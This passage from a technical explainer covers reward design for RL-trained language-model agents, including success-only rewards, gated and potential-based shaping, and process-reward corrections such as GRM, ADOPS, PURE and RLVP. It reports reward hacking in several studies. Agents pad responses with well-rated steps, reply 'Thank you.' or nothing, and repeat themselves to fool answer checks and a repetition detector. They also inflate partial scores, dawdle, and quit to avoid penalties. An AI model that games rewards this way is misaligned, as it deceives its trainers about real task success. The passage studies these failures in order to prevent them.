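All five runs of the smaller model, which has 8 billion parameters, collapsed with the success-only reward. Before training, it didn't produce a single complete itinerary in testing. The larger model succeeded on 0.6 percent of requests, enough for about one in twenty groups of eight attempts to contain a success. Wu and colleagues' model, with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 33.8 percent with a similar reward, most likely because it had already been trained on demonstrations.

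With the schedule, the smaller model got past the cold start and finished training on a success-only reward without collapsing. It still did worse than when it was trained with SUM throughout, possibly because the switch to the second stage came too early, after only 100 steps. With the larger model, the differences were not statistically significant.

Zhu and colleagues argue that all the stages have the same optimal policy, which would leave little need to end with success alone. This is true if some policy can satisfy every request, because only a perfect itinerary earns the maximum, but otherwise the optimal policies can differ. A policy that always breaks one commonsense rule earns 2.875 under SUM, while one that succeeds half the time and otherwise earns nothing averages 2.5. If the highest achievable success rate is 60 percent, the earlier bound for rewards with partial credit guarantees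 a success rate of only 6 percent under SUM and 40 percent under MACRO. SUCCESS guarantees the full 60 percent, which is the theoretical reason to finish with it.

SUM worked well, and longer training with it took both Planner-R1 models above 56 percent. Its partial credit is hard to exploit because a program checks each constraint and success requires meeting all of them. Partial credit from a learned model is riskier. In *RSPO*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a shopping agent only on step scores from a model that predicted success. The agent's success rate rose and then fell, while its step scores kept climbing.

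### Exploring with one reward and learning from another

Liu and colleagues' method uses the step scores without rewarding the final agent for them. It makes a copy of the agent and trains the copy on step scores for three updates. The copy then makes its own attempts, which the trainer scores by their actual results instead of by step. The original agent trains for three updates on the success reward. Most of the attempts it trains on are its own, and one-eighth are the copy's most successful ones. The cycle repeats. If the copy learns to collect step scores without buying the right product, its attempts get a low reward and the original agent rarely trains on them.

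With GRPO and a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised success from 65.1 to 70.6 percent on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and from 69.0 to 74.7 percent on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. The gains are about as large as the variation between the three runs of each method. The method also takes more computation than the number of training steps indicates, because the researchers didn't count the copy's updates. When they trained the copy on success instead, with the same extra computation, WebShop success was 64.1 percent, so the step scores seem to have helped beyond the effect of the additional training.

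### Hardening a gate during training

Gated rewards can follow a schedule too. Verma warns that gating on success when the agent almost never succeeds recreates the cold start, and recommends demonstrations, partial credit or a curriculum first. A trainer might begin with the additive sum and gradually close the gate:

R = S(1 + λA) + (1 − h)(1 − S)λA

Here h rises from 0 to 1 during training. At 0, failed attempts keep all their auxiliary rewards, and at 1 they keep none.

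With GRPO, closing the gate gradually by raising h from 0 to 1 has a much less gradual effect than it seems. If every attempt in a group fails, the rewards are (1 − h)λ times the auxiliary scores, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels that factor. For example, suppose four attempts at the booking form all fail, and the one that fills in fields endlessly has an auxiliary score of 3.0 while the others have 0.6. The endless filling gets an advantage of +1.73 whether h is 0 or 0.99, and the signal disappears only when h reaches 1. The change becomes gradual if the division is left out, or if the hard gate is applied to a growing share of tasks, much as Fu removed hints from a growing share of attempts.

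An agent can keep habits it learned from the early reward after that reward is removed. Suppose partial credit has taught the booking agent to succeed in 20 percent of its serious attempts, but it spends 95 percent of all attempts retyping fields. Its overall success rate is 1 percent, so 92 percent of groups of eight attempts contain no success. After the switch to a success-only reward, training on these groups no longer reinforces retyping, but it doesn't discourage it either. The agent has to unlearn the habit from the remaining 8 percent. Without the habit, 83 percent of groups would contain a success.

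Habits that don't prevent success can last even longer. If the agent always checks a field five times before submitting the form correctly, the success reward reinforces the checking too. Once successes are common, a gated penalty for extra actions can remove the habit.

The trainer should therefore use the success rate to decide when to switch. Both TravelPlanner studies switched at fixed points in training, which could be too early for a weak model or keep a strong one on partial credit longer than necessary. With groups of eight, a success rate of 20 percent is a reasonable point to consider switching, provided that the successes aren't all on the easiest tasks. If the partial score keeps rising while the success rate stalls or falls, the agent may be learning to exploit the partial score, and training on it for longer will make the habit harder to remove.

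## Step-by-step signals that need no gate

A hard gate cancels progress rewards in every attempt that fails. A trainer can instead use step-by-step signals in every attempt and choose ones that don't let an agent collect reward endlessly. For example, the trainer can take reward back when the agent loses progress, cap the total reward for progress, or replace progress rewards with penalties for steps that a program can recognize as bad.

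### Rewarding the change in a score

*Potential-based shaping* starts with a score for every state. This score, the potential Φ(s), estimates how promising the state is. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding this reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged, whatever potential the trainer chooses. They also proved that any other reward for moving between states, except a rescaling of the task's own reward, can make a worse policy optimal in some environment.

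Suppose the first four squares in the five-square bicycle example have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, the goal has a potential of 0, and there is no discounting. Among the first four squares, shaping adds 3 for a move right and subtracts 3 for a move left, so going back and forth gains nothing from shaping and still loses a point per move. The last move, onto the goal, loses 9 from shaping. The straight ride therefore gets 3 + 3 + 3 − 9 = 0 from shaping and keeps its return of 97.

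The same cancellation works for any route and any discount factor. The discounted shaping rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it again. Every potential between the first and the last cancels this way, so an attempt of T moves gets a total of

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The agent can't change its starting state. If the final potential is zero, every attempt from that state gets the same total shaping reward, −Φ(s₀), however many loops it contains. In an attempt that never ends, the final term shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded (*Calculus on MDPs*, 2022).

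Individual steps of a loop can still earn reward, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against assuming otherwise. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the potential is minus the number of squares left to the goal. A bicycle that stands still at the start, four squares away, earns 0.9 × (−4) + 4 = 0.4 at every step. If it stands there forever, those rewards add up to 0.4 / (1 − 0.9) = 4 after discounting. The straight ride earns 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1, which also add up to 4 after discounting, so standing still earns no more than riding to the goal.

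The final potential has to be zero because the agent can influence where an attempt ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. One gives no reward but has a potential of 1,000, and the other gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. Entering the first is worth 1,000γ and entering the second is worth 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the state with no reward whenever γ is above about 0.1. If both potentials are set to zero, the agent prefers the state with the reward. The rule also applies when a time limit ends the attempt. A bicycle that runs out of time on the fourth square has to lose its 9 points, even though that square keeps its potential in attempts that pass through it.

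### Why a group of failures still teaches nothing

Potential-based shaping is useless to an algorithm that scores whole attempts, because of the same property that makes it safe. In GRPO, all the attempts in a group start from the same state, so shaping adds the same constant to each total, and subtracting the group's average removes it. Suppose the potential in the booking task rises by 0.1 for each correct field. An agent that fills in all four fields and stops at the review page earns 0.4 but loses it when the attempt ends, so its total is 0, the same as for an agent that never opened the form.

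Crediting each step only with the rewards that come after it doesn't solve this. From state sₜ onwards, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(sₜ) whatever the agent does next. Potentials help algorithms that judge an action partly by the estimated value of the state it leads to, as DQN does. In the simplest methods of this kind, adding the potential has the same effect as giving the agent Φ as its initial estimate of each state's value, which it can use before it has ever succeeded.

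*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that when reaching the goal is the only source of reward, setting the final potential to zero gives every failed attempt the same return. Its method therefore keeps the final potential instead of setting it to zero, which speeds up learning but loses the guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

### Keeping the final score

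In *TEV*, Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) made the same trade-off for language-model agents. They built 1,170 long computer tasks, such as turning six months of messy sales records into a clean database. A program first generates the correct result, then corrupts the files the agent will receive. Because the correct state after each stage of the work is recorded, another program can score the agent's files after every turn.

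The potential is the weighted share of stages completed, from 0 to 1. A stage gets no more credit than the weakest stage it depends on, so correct totals calculated from a wrong table earn nothing. Each turn earns the change in potential, multiplied by 0.25, and the agent keeps whatever it has at the end. Over a whole attempt, the reward is

R = S + 0.25 × Φ(s_T)

An agent that repeatedly breaks and repairs a table gains nothing, because each break subtracts as much reward as the repair adds. The progress reward is also a *bounded credit*, meaning its total can't exceed a fixed limit, here 0.25, however long the attempt lasts.

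A success earns 1.25 and a failure at most 0.25, so no failed attempt can outrank a success. As with other partial credit, a policy that always fails can still earn more on average than one that sometimes succeeds. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues prove that the less successful of two policies can earn the higher average reward only if their success rates are less than 20 percentage points apart. This proof gives no guarantee on a hard task where no policy succeeds even 20 percent of the time.

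To see how often terminal rewards leave nothing to learn from, they tested a 27-billion-parameter model before and after training, running groups of eight attempts on 12 versions of the sales-data task. All 192 attempts got a terminal reward of 0, so none of the 24 groups would have given GRPO a signal. The potentials differed within every group, with final values between 0.05 and 1. In one group, one agent built the complete database but never submitted it, two submitted incomplete databases, and five ran out of context.

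These groups show that the progress reward supplies a signal, but they don't show that the signal leads to success. Half of the attempts came from the trained model, which had already learned from this kind of reward and still never passed. To measure success, Hu, Pramanick and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter model with different rewards and tested it on 18 other tasks, with five attempts at each.

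| Training | Average partial score | Attempts that succeeded (%) | Tasks solved at least once | GPU-hours per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 6 | 1 of 18 | – |
| Terminal reward alone | 0.25 | 6 | 1 of 18 | 16.7 |
| Terminal reward, plus the potential itself at every turn | 0.29 | 6 | 1 of 18 | 9.7 |
| Terminal reward, plus changes in the potential | 0.29 | 7 | 2 of 18 | 9.0 |

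Terminal reward alone produced no measurable improvement. Adding changes in the potential to the reward raised the partial score a little, but the model solved only one more task and succeeded only one or two more times in 90 attempts. That difference is too small to rule out luck, especially with one training run per method. The saving in computation is more convincing. The training procedure replaces groups whose attempts all score the same, and terminal reward alone probably produces many more of these groups.

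The third row shows why it matters to reward the change in potential. When the agent got the full potential again at every turn, the accumulated credits encouraged it to dawdle. Its attempts grew longer, and more of them ran out of context before it submitted anything.

### Making ratings add up to zero

Most reasoning problems have no record of the correct state at each step, so trainers rely on process reward models to rate the steps. *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2026) adapts two methods that let a trainer use these ratings without changing the optimal policy.

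The first, *Generalized Reward Matching* (GRM), cancels each added reward with deductions elsewhere in the attempt. In the original version of GRM, the deductions come after the reward and must grow to make up for discounting. At γ = 0.99, cancelling a reward of 1 after 1,000 steps takes a deduction of about 23,000. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested GRM and two related methods on Montezuma's Revenge, using them to correct a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations. None did better than the uncorrected bonus.

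Training for language models normally doesn't discount, so the deductions needn't grow. The new version simply subtracts the response's average rating from the rating of each step:

corrected rating = rating − average rating in the response

Suppose a model writes four steps with ratings of +1, +1, −1 and +1. Subtracting the average of 0.5 gives corrected ratings of +0.5, +0.5, −1.5 and +0.5, which add up to zero. Padding the response with well-rated steps therefore no longer raises its total. A response's total reward is now 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, so a policy's average reward is its success rate. Because the corrected ratings cancel out over a whole response, an algorithm has to credit steps separately to learn from them. If each step gets the sum of its own corrected rating and the later ones, the four steps get 0, −0.5, −1 and +0.5, and the bad third step still has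 the lowest value.

The second method, *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping* (ADOPS), changes ratings only when they would disturb the ranking. It first finds the highest total rating that a correct response can get. It then raises the total of every other correct response to that level, and lowers a wrong response's total if that response would otherwise earn as much as a correct one. Every wrong response then earns less than a correct one, though the difference can be small.

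Both methods preserve the optimal policy, which here means answering every prompt correctly, but they can rank models that can't do this differently. Under GRM, a model that is right more often always has the higher average reward, but under ADOPS, a model that is always wrong but gets excellent ratings could earn more than one that is right half the time and gets poor ratings on its wrong answers.

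Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues tested the methods on about 84,000 existing responses to 5,750 questions, with each step labelled +1 or −1. For each question, they looked for the responses with the highest total reward. With the raw labels, 10.6 percent of all responses had the highest total for their question, and about three in ten of these (3.2 percent of all responses) had the wrong answer. With either GRM or ADOPS, none of the top-scoring responses was wrong.

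The result for the raw labels is evidence that adding up ratings can reward wrong answers, but the zeros follow from how the methods work and would appear in any such dataset. The researchers rescored existing responses without training a model, so the experiment can't show whether the corrected ratings help a model learn.

### Counting only the worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, attribute much of the hacking of process reward models to adding up the ratings of the steps. Their method, PURE, instead gives a response the rating of its worst step. That step and every step before it get this rating as their credit, and later steps get 0.

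| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.7 |
| Credit when ratings are added up | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Credit from the worst step | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |

If steps 1 and 2 only discuss how to approach the problem and step 3 contains the mistake, adding up the ratings strongly rewards the discussion. Cheng and colleagues saw a model learn to write this kind of discussion and never solve the problem. Using only the lowest rating removes the reward for padding, because extra steps with good ratings can't raise it. It also keeps the credit within the range of a single rating, however long the response is.

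They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on about 8,000 problems and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks. The scores in the table come from the best saved version of each model, except for the run that added up ratings.

| Reward | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 39.5 |
| Answer check alone | 48.3 |
| Ratings added up | about 30 at step 80 |
| Worst rating | 49.3 |
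| Worst rating, plus an answer check on a tenth of the problems | 53.3 |

Training on the sum of the ratings collapsed at step 25, even when the researchers included some answer checks. Training on the lowest rating took about 30 percent as many steps to reach the same accuracy as training on the answer check. The combined reward's five-point lead over the answer check, shown in the last row, is less certain than it looks because 4.5 of those points come from a single benchmark, AMC23, where it scored 82.5 percent against 60. Two other models also did best with the combined reward, scoring about three to four points higher than with the answer check.

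PURE doesn't stop a model from leaving out the difficult step, because a response with no risky step keeps a high worst rating. Around step 270, the model trained on ratings alone began to give replies such as "Thank you." or nothing at all. The process reward model's rating of a step doesn't depend on whether anything follows, so these replies got good ratings. The same thing happened in every run without answer checks. Adding checks for a tenth of the problems kept training stable.

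Answer checks also produced false passes, however. In a run that doubled the weight of the ratings, the check began to accept long, repetitive responses as correct, and training collapsed within five steps. The researchers tried giving no reward to responses that a repetition detector flagged, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

### Penalizing steps that are plainly wrong

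A program can easily detect that an agent has deleted a database, but it often can't detect whether the agent is making progress. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) therefore recommend keeping the reward for success and adding penalties for actions that break a checkable rule. Their example is an agent that makes phone calls for its user. It might settle a billing dispute faster by calling outside business hours, so rewarding only success could encourage it to break a rule against such calls.

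They explain when an extra signal can help by splitting up the variance of the rewards within a group. Let S be success, P the score for the agent's path, and β the weight of that score. Then

Var(S + βP) = Var(S) + β²Var(P) + 2β × Cov(S, P)

If every attempt fails, S is always 0, so the first and last terms vanish. This leaves β²Var(P), which is above zero only if the attempts have different path scores. Suppose four attempts fail and two of them delete files, giving path scores of −1, −1, 0 and 0. The variance of P is 0.25, so the algorithm can learn to avoid deleting files even though no attempt completed the task.

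Progress rewards have to meet the same condition, and on hard tasks they often don't. Li and Shi considered rewarding a bug-fixing agent for the share of failing tests it repaired. Two-thirds of the 48 bugs they examined had only one failing test, so partial credit was impossible. On the rest, a 30-billion-parameter model repaired no tests in 156 attempts. A trainer can check for this by scoring a few attempts before training starts.

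Progress rewards worked better in theorem proving, where a proof checker can count the goals that remain. A four-billion-parameter model reached a 90 percent success rate after an average of 4.4 training iterations when rewarded for each drop in that count, compared with 7.0 when rewarded only for success. With both methods, it eventually solved nearly all the problems. In an earlier single run, training with progress rewards had appeared 2.4 times as fast, but repeating the run with the same settings reversed the result, so Li and Shi based their conclusions on five runs per method.

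The main test of penalties used TerminalBench, a set of tasks that an agent does by typing shell commands. The rules flagged destructive commands, such as ones that delete whole directories. The model had four billion parameters. The figures are averages and standard deviations over five runs.

| | Success reward alone | Success reward and penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per attempt | 3.71 ± 0.52 | 0.66 ± 0.63 |
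| Tasks completed (%) | 12.2 ± 7.6 | 9.7 ± 6.0 |
| Productive actions per attempt | about 4 | about 13 |

Violations fell by more than 80 percent, and this wasn't because the agent did less. The 2.5-point difference in success is well within the variation between runs, but with so few successes the experiment could easily miss a real loss. On simpler simulated tasks, where the agents usually succeeded, penalties brought violations close to zero and success stayed high.

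Besides penalties, the full method gives the agent a small credit for doing what a rule requires, such as checking a precondition, and shows it a few demonstrations of correct behaviour. Without these additions, results varied much more between runs.

### When doing nothing is the safest action

An agent penalised only for mistakes can avoid the penalty by doing nothing. Li and Shi trained a 30-billion-parameter model to prove theorems with only a penalty for failed proof steps, and success fell to almost zero in all three runs. When they added a reward for progress, two runs still collapsed and the third reached 100 percent. The version with the most consistent results had no penalty and used a hard gate, rewarding progress only if the proof eventually succeeded.

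A reward for success doesn't always prevent this collapse. Like the deduction for each action in the booking example, penalties can make quitting the better choice for an agent that rarely succeeds. When every attempt in a group fails, the success reward contributes nothing, so the penalties alone determine which attempts the algorithm reinforces. A harmless attempt that did no work then gets as high an advantage as a careful one that nearly succeeded.

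The rules also have to be precise. Li and Shi tried replacing them with a copy of the model that judged whether each action broke a rule. The judge caught every violation, but about 6 percent of the actions it flagged broke no rule. Agents trained with the exact rules averaged 0.38 violations per attempt, against 0.94 with the judge. The agents trained with the judge completed no tasks, which Li and Shi attribute to the false flags.

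Neither penalties nor credits can teach an agent an action that it never tries. Li and Shi showed this with a task in which the agent had to read an access-control file and request permission before writing to a protected file. If it skipped either step, the computer reported a successful write but left the file unchanged. The untrained model never read the access-control file, even when its instructions included the rule. Its success rate stayed at zero whether it was trained with reward for success alone, with DAPO's resampling, or with credits for the required steps. After a single demonstration, the agent learned to do the task perfectly, including on new examples.

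### Four ways to handle step-by-step signals

In the table, potentials have a final value of zero, and bounded credits are progress rewards that the agent keeps when it fails. The "best policy" is the one with the highest average reward.

| Method | Does it change the best policy? | Does it help all-fail groups? | What can an agent exploit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard gate | It can, within a limit set by the weight of the auxiliary rewards | No | False passes, and auxiliary rewards that conflict with success |
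| Potentials | No | No, if the algorithm scores whole attempts | False passes |
| Bounded credits | Yes, especially when success is rare | Yes, if attempts make different amounts of progress | Errors in the progress score, and high scores for unfinished work |
| Penalties for bad steps | Yes, and the best policy may be to do nothing | Yes, if only some attempts break a rule | Inaction, and harmful actions that no rule covers |
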